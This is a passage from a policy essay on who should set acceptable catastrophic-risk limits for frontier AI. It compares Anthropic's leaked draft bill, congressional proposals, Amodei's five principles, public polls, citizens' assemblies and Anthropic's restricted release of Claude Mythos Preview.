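But the draft copied only part of California's test. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" risk, while the draft requires a "foreseeable, imminent" one, and a danger can be enormous without being imminent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 2% chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people within the next five years. The expected toll is 20,000 deaths, yet a judge could reasonably find that the danger was not imminent. The same judge could block a model that was about to help a known gang kill 51 people. The critics focused on the number of deaths, but I suspect the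 word "imminent" would decide more cases.

This test is also narrower than the one Anthropic had asked for in public. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the framework Anthropic had advocated since June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). That framework would have let the government block a model that posed a "significant" risk of catastrophic harm, with no mention of imminence.

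California's figures are not an independent scientific standard either. Mowshowitz calls such thresholds a compromise between worried people who want them lower and an industry that wants them higher. In an early December post, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version of SB 53, but that the bill's author had to compromise until at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would stay neutral. A developer that cites California law is therefore citing terms that depended partly on what developers would accept.

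### The comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Safety advocates made the more serious complaint that Congress already had a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Both proposals rely on outside evaluators, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

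Several provisions of the FRONTIER Act would help officials see what developers are doing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a public register of frontier developers, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a yearly check by the Government Accountability Office on whether auditors are still independent of the companies they audit. Three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident don't require anyone to have been harmed, so officials would hear about some near misses. The post's criticism is that officials could still act only on large events.

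Anthropic's draft was better than FRONTIER in some respects. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security and notes that it covers containment failures and automated AI research.

Both proposals would override state frontier AI laws, such as those of California, New York and Illinois, but leave child-safety laws alone. An earlier version of the Obernolte–Trahan bill would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Even that version divided safety advocates. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that, as written, its sweeping override of state laws would do more harm than good.

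Anthropic's draft goes further, because it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. It would never let the Commerce Department write standards for evaluators or rules about what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could tighten the limit if it turned out to be too loose, which is odd given that Anthropic rewrote its own threshold for automated research three times this year.

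Cimino defended the draft by noting that the Atomic Energy Act also puts safety in federal hands, and that officials can already ask a court for urgent orders against workplace and chemical dangers. But both comparisons support the critics more than Anthropic. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a regulator writes binding rules and can refuse a licence. In workplace safety, the government sets binding standards in advance and seeks urgent court orders when serious harm is imminent despite them. Anthropic's draft would provide for urgent orders without binding standards.

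Mowshowitz adds that workplace accidents are an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He wants officials to be able to take a model down before arguing about it in court.

In October, Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state law was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In December, Amodei admitted that the text was too broad on this point and said Anthropic should not have made it look like a complete bill. He had not read it. Some congressional offices had asked to see the June framework in legislative language, and the company treated the request as a quick job, not as a major attempt to pass a law. Amodei accepted responsibility for the mistakes and now wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

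This explanation is believable for the packaging and the wording on state law, but it doesn't cover the limits on blocking a model. Anthropic also resisted the power to block a model in talks on a Senate bill, according to a summary of a Punchbowl report by the market news service Newsquawk. The company pushed for public disclosure of risks but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power.

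### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei asked for considerably more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in detail:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
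- Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

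These principles answer several objections to the October draft. Officials would license the testers, and the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. The principles also omit the word "imminent" and would let the government act against any model that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei still wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

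The principles do not specify who decides what is unacceptable. In the essay, Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster, because developers can change the odds by taking care. That is a fair point, but someone still has to decide when the odds are good enough. The essay's assurance that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is no more precise than the ratings in Anthropic's Risk Reports.

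After training a model, Anthropic already waits 14 days before letting it do research on making future models more capable. The company chose that period itself. If Congress adopted a waiting period, officials would have to ask whether two weeks is long enough to find a problem or just short enough to cause little delay. Amodei would presumably welcome the question, since he has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

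### Who fixes the tolerance in the rival proposals

The most important bipartisan effort in the Senate involves John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes its terms as of September. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models that it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. Anthropic's draft instead requires the government to go to court to stop a model.

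A duty of care does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Officials would have to decide how much prevention was enough, and judges would review their decisions, so the limit would emerge case by case. Ordinary negligence law developed that way over many decades. This would be slow for a technology that could do irreversible harm, although developers might learn a lot from the first few decisions.

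Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the national laboratories and other agencies to write hazard levels for AI. This makes good use of expertise the government already has, especially on nuclear and biological weapons. But a hazard level only describes how dangerous something is. It becomes a limit when a law attaches a consequence to it, such as a ban on releasing any model at level four. Attaching that consequence is a political decision, which Congress should not delegate to the agencies by accident.

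Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have Congress itself set the acceptable level of risk at zero. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Developers who broke the rules could go to prison for 20 years, TechSpot reports.

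Under the ban, Congress would clearly have chosen the limit itself, in a recorded vote for which voters could punish its members. But someone would still have to judge which systems have the precursor traits. If the list of traits is too broad, it would cover useful models that few people want to ban, and Congress might have to retreat as it did over saccharin. If it is too narrow, developers could train systems that fall just outside it. Casar has since described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

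After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California took a different approach with SB 53, which lets developers decide how much risk is tolerable. Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025, and the legislature based SB 53 on its recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the result "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

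| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who tests | Who can stop a release | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | Congress, using figures that Anthropic proposed | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The release goes ahead |
| Amodei's five principles | The government, by deciding what is "unacceptable" | Agencies or testers they license | The government, after a set process | Depends on the process |
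| FRONTIER Act | Congress, by defining the incidents that count | Licensed evaluators | Federal officials, only over large events | The release goes ahead |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Officials and judges, under a duty of care | Still in dispute in September | The government, subject to a court challenge | The release goes ahead |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Congress, at zero for banned systems | Officials, to identify banned systems | Courts, by enforcing the ban | The ban still applies |
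| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Nobody | The release goes ahead |

The last column may matter most in practice. An agency can fail to act because it lacks staff, because it has missed something, or because a minister or president doesn't want it to. If it doesn't act, the developer sets its own limit in four of the six rows.

### Setting, approving and ratifying

A public body sets a risk tolerance when it writes the limit itself, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive did for nuclear plants. It approves a release when it examines a particular model and gives permission. It ratifies a tolerance when it formally adopts a limit proposed by a company or someone else. A government can do any of these without the others, and each makes officials answerable for something different.

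If officials set the limit, voters and courts know who is responsible for it. The officials have to publish a figure and give reasons, and anyone can object that the figure is too high. But officials may choose badly if they don't understand the technology, and they may then hesitate to revise a figure they are publicly responsible for.

Approval makes officials responsible for each model they allow, so after a disaster they could not claim that they hadn't been consulted. But an agency can approve models for years without stating how much risk it accepts. Its standard can then loosen slightly with each decision, and outsiders would have trouble proving it. The agency could also refuse one developer's model for a risk it had recently accepted from a competitor.

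Ratification suits a government that has authority but little expertise, because the developer contributes what it knows and the government is answerable for the result. In a hypothetical case, a developer proposes to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its models contribute to a catastrophe. A federal commission publishes the proposal, hears from scientists, insurers and members of the public, and decides to accept only 1 in 100,000. The developer must then work within the stricter limit and return to the commission if it wants a looser one.

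This works only if the commission can say no and doesn't let the first number proposed sway its judgment. If the developer had opened with 1 in 1,000, the commission might have thought it was being tough by insisting on 1 in 10,000. Asking several developers and an independent body for proposals at the same time would help.

The government's silence should never count as approval. Under Anthropic's draft, a model could stay on the market because Commerce had examined it and found nothing wrong, or because nobody at Commerce had looked. The public could not tell which, and in either case the developer could say it was operating with the government's knowledge. A law could avoid this by requiring an official to sign a decision and publish the reasons.

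On this view, the complaint that Anthropic had named an acceptable death toll is partly misplaced, because anyone may propose a number. If Congress had debated Anthropic's figures in public and enacted them, its members would have had to defend them as their own. The procedure was worse than the number, because Anthropic shared the text with a few congressional offices, as companies often do, and the people at risk found out from a leak.

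### Capture

A regulator may come to serve the industry it regulates. Developers have money and employ most of the people who understand the models. In the December post, Amodei recalled studying the economics of regulatory capture during the fight over SB 1047 and concluding that capture does happen in some industries, but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation mostly makes no sense. The post also describes a chief executive personally writing alternative versions of a state bill and discussing them with its sponsors. I don't think that was improper, and it may well have improved the bill, but it shows how close a developer can get to the people who write its rules.

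Leaving the decision with the developer would hardly solve the problem of regulatory capture, since the developer is the one who would capture the agency. Congress could make capture harder by charging every frontier developer a fee and letting the agency choose who evaluates whom, so that evaluators would not have to please a client to get their next contract. A published limit would also help, because an agency that wanted to favour the industry would have to change the number in public.

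### Delay

A frontier model may be out of date within months, so it could lose much of its value to its developer during a slow review, and patients or scientists would wait longer to benefit from it. How much delay is tolerable depends on what happens to models that officials have not yet reviewed.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers finish ten frontier models a year, that one in ten is too dangerous to release, and that an agency can examine only four a year but never makes a mistake. If developers can release a model unless officials object, six go out unexamined, and on average 0.6 of those are too dangerous. If developers must wait for permission, no dangerous model goes out, but on average 5.4 harmless ones are left waiting for review.

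Neither result is attractive, and the obvious remedy is to pay for more examiners. Until then, the choice depends on how much harm the worst model could do. Delaying a harmless model by three months usually deprives the public of some benefits, which may include saved lives if the model speeds up medicine, but a pandemic started by a model can't be undone. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for the few most capable models and weak for the rest, and most of these proposals already limit their scope in roughly this way.

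### An agency under presidential control

Anthropic had a recent reason to fear an agency with too much discretion. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that any foreign person would need a licence to use them. Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for every customer. The Commerce Department partly reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, according to S&P Global.

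Lutnick relied on export control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use unprecedented. House members of both parties demanded to know why the administration had done it and whether other companies should expect the same. Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that the government had given no official explanation. According to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026), Amodei reportedly thought the government's concern was vague and rested on a misunderstanding, but still said the government should be able to restrict dangerous models.

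Hashim sees the October draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious executive branch. Amodei defends the draft in the December post, arguing that agencies with unlimited power to block a model often follow no disciplined procedure and may end up more lenient, while agencies that must justify their decisions to a court tend to be stricter and more rigorous.

The June order supports half of this. An official with wide discretion acted without publishing reasons and then partly backed down, but he was not lenient. The Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a medicine off the market until it is satisfied, also gets more complaints about excessive caution than about leniency. Discipline seems to come from having to give reasons that a court can review, which doesn't require the government to ask the court first. The Senate draft would let officials act and the company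 appeal, which keeps that discipline without leaving a dangerous model running during the court case.

The October draft would also require a president who wanted to punish a developer to convince a judge, but it would not restrain a president who wanted to keep a favoured company's model on the market. That president would only have to tell Commerce not to file a case, and no other agency, state legislature or state court could step in. Such favouritism is at least as realistic a danger as unfair punishment, since the present administration has mostly preferred to let developers police themselves. Congress could reduce the danger by letting someone outside the president's control, such as a state attorney general, bring the case too. A numerical limit in the statute would help against both favouritism and unfair punishment, because a president could not quietly change it.

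Cimino said that the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If so, the draft might not even have prevented a repeat of the June order.

### Where the proposals stood in December

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Semafor reported in September that Hill staff thought only the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill had a chance of passing before 2027, and that it might appear within a week. At the end of November, Stanton still described American AI legislation as largely stalled. The FRONTIER Act and the Sanders–Casar ban will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Anthropic's draft never became a bill. Amodei isn't sure whether the company will write another, and may offer members of Congress a looser framework to draw on.

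Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised comprehensive legislation. Kelly's hazard levels should get more attention then, as should the proposals of Senator Maria Cantwell and of Representatives Beyer and Jacobs. Amodei's support may not have much influence, since *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the five principles have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

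President Trump could also veto any bill that passes. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects a veto and thinks a bipartisan majority large enough to override it is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate, because voters showed in the midterm elections that they were unhappy about AI. But no one can tell from an election whether those voters would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe, a 1 in a million chance, or none.

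## Asking the public: polls, citizens' assemblies and company consultations

Polls measure public opinion on AI more directly than elections do, and in 2026 Americans' answers were fairly consistent. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, 86% wanted to make AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but this doesn't show whom people would trust instead. In a Fox News poll from late 2025, voters wanted caution but largely disagreed about who should regulate AI (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

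### What the polls ask about pace

Poll answers about the pace of AI depend a good deal on the choices offered. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites one by the Wall Street Journal. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10–11 June by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

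| Poll | Who was asked | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Wall Street Journal, 2026 | Americans | A pause in AI development and data center construction, to put safeguards in place | 63% in favour |
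| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 for care |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Likely voters | Mandatory safety standards against various alternatives | Standards won every time |

In the Wall Street Journal poll, 63% supported a pause, but when Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, only 30% wanted to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. According to Austin, the Journal's figure also covers data centers, which many people oppose for local reasons. Support for mandatory standards seems firmer, since it held up against every alternative the AI Policy Institute tried.

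The AP-NORC poll also bears on the main official argument against slowing down, which is that China would gain. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

None of these questions includes a probability, and according to *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), polls provide only "broad indicators" of what people want. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The polls support this objection, but they don't show how many bad things the public would accept.

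### What experts say about who should decide

Experts have answered a more specific question about who should set the limits. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts, of 379 invited, responded to 98 statements in September and October 2024. The team included researchers from the OECD's AI policy group and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Participants generally agreed that several parties should set thresholds together, rather than AI companies or governments alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce.

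About 70% of the people invited belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts, who may be unusually supportive of multi-party processes. The survey also had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea. "Several parties" is an incomplete answer, because someone must make the final decision when they disagree. The questionnaire listed the public's preferences as one possible basis for a risk threshold, alongside expert opinion, cost-benefit analysis and limits from other industries. The experts reached no consensus on how to justify a specific threshold.

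### What developers have asked the public

OpenAI once considered letting the public decide more than how its chatbot behaves. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba asked Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, how far public deliberation could settle decisions about AI policy, in a conversation the ministry published. In 2023 OpenAI launched a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI and chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to build prototypes for collecting public opinion. Its suggested topics included whether a chatbot should give medical advice or emotional support. OpenAI said the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions, at least for now.

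Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who advised the programme, wrote in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. She also describes consultations by Anthropic and Meta.

| Year | Company | People consulted | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Meta | Nearly 6,500 in 32 countries | Bullying and harassment in virtual reality |
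| 2023 | OpenAI, with the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans | Which dangers of AI worried them most |
| 2023 | Anthropic, with the same partner | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for how a chatbot should behave |
| 2023 and 2024 | Meta | More than 1,000 each time, in several countries | Chatbots' transparency, cultural sensitivity and data retention |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries | How they use AI and hope to use it |

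None of these exercises included a question about how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept. OpenAI's 2023 survey came closest, but its ranking of worries doesn't show how much of any risk respondents would accept. In another conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang said the respondents seemed to want good governance and an OpenAI more accountable to its users.

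Anthropic's 2023 project, Collective Constitutional AI, had the clearest technical result. The company trained a model on principles that members of the public had written and voted on, and in some areas the model was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from Claude and a few outside experts. Landemore complains that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in writing it.

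Asking people about chatbots first is reasonable, because they can judge a chatbot's behaviour from experience. It is also safer for the company, which can supply a more polite model if the public wants one but might have to cancel a release if the public rejects a 1 in 1,000 risk.

### Landemore and Tang's proposal

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang propose putting the question of how fast frontier AI should advance to a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue together before making recommendations. They argue that the assembly should represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

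In mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all spoke in favour of pacing frontier AI development, yet the race went on. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a situation game theorists take from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. For AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

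Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two developers each get 4 if both slow down. A developer that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gets 0. If a developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down gets it 4*q* on average, compared with 3 for racing. It should therefore slow down voluntarily if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will too.

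If racing while the rival slows down is instead worth 6, the expected value of racing is 6*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 + 3*q*. This is more than the 4*q* expected from slowing down, however confident the developer is that its rival will slow down too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance can't solve it. The proposal therefore depends on whether companies and governments prefer a shared slowdown to a lead.

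Landemore and Tang think they do, and see two linked stag hunts, one among the companies and one between Washington and Beijing. This is plausible for some of the companies, though their statements don't commit them to anything. It is harder to believe about the US government. President Trump has opposed slowing down, and according to Austin he threatened the companies with the government's criminal and regulatory powers if they tried. A Federal Trade Commission official said the country had to win the race "absolutely". People who talk like this seem to want the lead for its own sake.

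If it is a stag hunt, the players need a way to verify each other's conduct and a witness they all believe. Embedded evaluators could do the verifying, but Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds will not reassure a rival government. An assembly that no company or government controls might be more credible, but its members couldn't inspect a training run themselves, so China would still have to trust the evaluators who informed them.

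### How a global assembly could work

Landemore had already described a way to consult the whole world in her August essay. Given several years, she would hold meetings in as many countries as possible and finish with a global assembly. This idea goes back to Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, who took European Union panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens as a model. Because there may not be several years, she now suggests three stages:

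1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do. This could produce a draft within months.
2. People would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier results.

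Assembly organisers usually invite a large random sample and then select from the people who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and so on. In 2024, for example, Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and ended up with 447 members, about 1 in 450 of the numbers contacted, according to Tang. Matching by age and region helps, but it can't fully correct for volunteers being more interested than people who don't volunteer.

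Members then hear from experts and question them. For an assembly on the pace of AI development, the experts would presumably include developers, their critics and the evaluators who have seen the models. Whoever picks the experts has a lot of influence, so the organisers would need to be as independent as the members.

Landemore's consultation is about what AI is for, a much broader subject than the pace of its development. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) suggests the more manageable task of judging how much risk society is willing to bear. An assembly could also meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do when there is no time to consult anyone. This work would suit ordinary people better than assessing models, which they could leave to scientists.

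The result of Landemore's three stages would not legally bind anyone. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners cite against violators. Countries and companies that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. These penalties would hurt most countries far more than the United States, which has the leading developers and designs the best chips. The Universal Declaration also took decades to gain its authority, while Amodei's warnings are about the next 6–12 months.

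### Taiwan, Iceland and France

Governments have adopted the recommendations of some assemblies and ignored others. Taiwan's 2024 assembly considered fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated likenesses of famous people. The members met online in groups of ten, and an idea went forward only if its supporter could persuade the other nine. An AI system then combined the proposals from all 44 groups. Tang, one of the assembly's organisers, reports that 85% of the members agreed with the package and the rest could accept it, that several parties then backed legislation, and that impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Other measures may have contributed to the fall.

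In 2010, after Iceland's banks collapsed, about 950 randomly chosen people met to discuss principles for a new constitution. The next year, a council of 25 citizens, who were not randomly selected, wrote a draft and took comments online. In a 2012 referendum, about two-thirds of voters wanted the draft to be the basis of a new constitution, but parliament never adopted it. Among other changes, the draft would have given votes equal weight across the country, which threatened some of the politicians who had to approve it.

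France's climate convention of 2019–20 falls somewhere between the two. Its 150 members made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter" but immediately rejected three, and Parliament weakened others. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which favours such assemblies, says that more than 60% were implemented. The members, however, gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals. Both assessments can be right, since a weakened proposal may still count as implemented.

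In Taiwan, the ministry that called the assembly already wanted to act, and hardly anyone defends scam advertisements. An assembly on the pace of AI would ask the American and Chinese governments to give up an advantage that both want, so Iceland is the closer comparison. Iceland's parliament didn't adopt the draft constitution even after a majority backed it in a referendum, and a global assembly wouldn't have a referendum majority behind it.

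### Whether people can judge small probabilities

Critics doubt that ordinary people can give a stable answer about very small risks. Suppose AI has a 0.01% chance each year of killing everyone on Earth. A pollster could truthfully describe this risk as a 99.99% chance of being safe this year, as about a 1% chance of extinction within a century, or as an average of 800,000 deaths a year. Few people would react the same way to all three descriptions.

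The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed a similar effect in the 1980s. They described two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When they said that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When they said instead that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it.

This is a serious problem for a telephone poll, but less so for an assembly. Over several days, members can see the same risk described in different ways, compare it with dangers they already live with, as Britain's nuclear regulator did, and notice when their answers conflict. Framing can also sway executives and officials, and a developer's staff have financial reasons to prefer the reassuring description. An assembly could also avoid percentages by deciding what a developer must prove before a release,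 and who must agree.

Framing by the organisers is harder to deal with, particularly in Landemore's first stage, where AI models would summarise what people said. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey. The models' answers often expressed more extreme values than those of the average respondent in any of 88 countries, and tended to cover a narrower range of moral views than is found across the world. Landemore suggests having several models debate each other to create a record of their disagreements, but acknowledges that a few companies would still control them all.

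### People outside the deciding country

If an American assembly accepted a 1 in 10,000 risk of a pandemic, people in Kenya and Brazil would bear that risk too, without having had a say. The same would be true if Congress set the limit. Most countries have no frontier developer of their own to regulate and no power over developers elsewhere.

A global assembly would address this directly, but in a way that powerful countries would dislike. If 200 seats matched the world's population, the United States would have about 8, China 34 and India 36. Those shares fairly reflect who would die in a worldwide catastrophe. But American senators would almost certainly refuse to obey such an assembly, and members from authoritarian countries might not feel free to disagree with their governments.

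A more modest option would give the global assembly an advisory role and leave each country to make its own decision. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by the Ada Lovelace Institute and others, wants to put community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance, and has sent recommendations to the organisers of the UN's AI dialogue. Landemore also wants the UN to convene the final assembly, partly to keep the companies that start the process from controlling it. An advisory assembly wouldn't give people abroad a veto, but even a government that ignored its advice would know what risk it was imposing on them and what they thought of it.

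### Consultation without power

A company or government can use a consultation to make a decision it has already taken look democratic. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam write about online participation in the Obama administration and in Singapore. They warn that such projects can attract many participants without giving them real influence unless an institution commits to using the results. The danger is greater for AI under Landemore's proposal, which would start with the companies' own chatbots and so rely on developers to collect opinions that might restrain them.

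Landemore concedes that the first results would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of throwing the constitutions away. But many women struggled for decades to win the vote, and a risk that ends in catastrophe can't be corrected afterwards. She argues more convincingly that the alternative at present is no consultation at all.

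The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes the focus on assemblies chosen by lot and argues for studying the lasting groups through which citizens influence events instead. An assembly that meets for a few weekends and dissolves can't campaign for its recommendations or punish a politician who ignores them. A permanent assembly, like the one in Paris, could at least ask a year later what had happened to its recommendations.

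The sponsor can also commit in advance to how it will respond to an assembly's conclusions. Nuclear regulators did not have to accept the comments they received on their draft limits, but they had to decide in public and could enforce the result. A developer could promise that if an assembly rejected its risk tolerance as too high, it would either adopt the assembly's stricter one or delay the release and publish its reasons for disagreeing. Without such a promise, the company could cite the assembly only when it agreed with the company.

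## Withholding a model: Claude Mythos Preview

Consultations and regulators mostly deal with releases that might be too dangerous, but in April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release. It considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking, so it gave access only to organisations it had picked. The public had no more say in this decision than it would have had in a release.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

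Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is also very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to make sure it would not damage the company's own systems. They found it could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and write working attacks on them, without human help. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model had found thousands of serious flaws by 7 April, when Anthropic published its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

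Attackers can exploit the same software flaws that defenders would repair. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, attackers could have started work at the same time as defenders. The company expected similar abilities to spread soon anyway and wanted to give defenders a head start. Some outsiders found this convincing, including the software developer Willison (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

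Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision to restrict the model did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it still rated catastrophic risks as low. Its executives could therefore have released the model without breaking that policy. They hoped to release models of this class once they had safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs, but the announcement did not set a test for when those safeguards would be good enough.

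### Who got access

Eleven organisations joined Project Glasswing, the restricted release, at its launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and limited all of them to cybersecurity work. It offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

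Anthropic's criterion was that these organisations' systems make up a very large share of what attackers can target. That is sensible, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it. But it doesn't explain why one large bank got access and its competitors did not. The announcement included a way for open-source maintainers to apply, but none for hospitals or small banks. Anthropic also had business ties with some of the partners. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon runs so much of the internet that any fair selection would probably have included it, but outsiders couldn't check how Anthropic made the harder choices.

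American officials heard about the model early. About a week before the launch, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety by phone with the heads of large technology companies, according to Heise's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. An unnamed Anthropic official told the Miami Herald that the company had briefed senior people across the government, including staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that on launch day, Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, warned the heads of Wall Street banks about the danger from the model.

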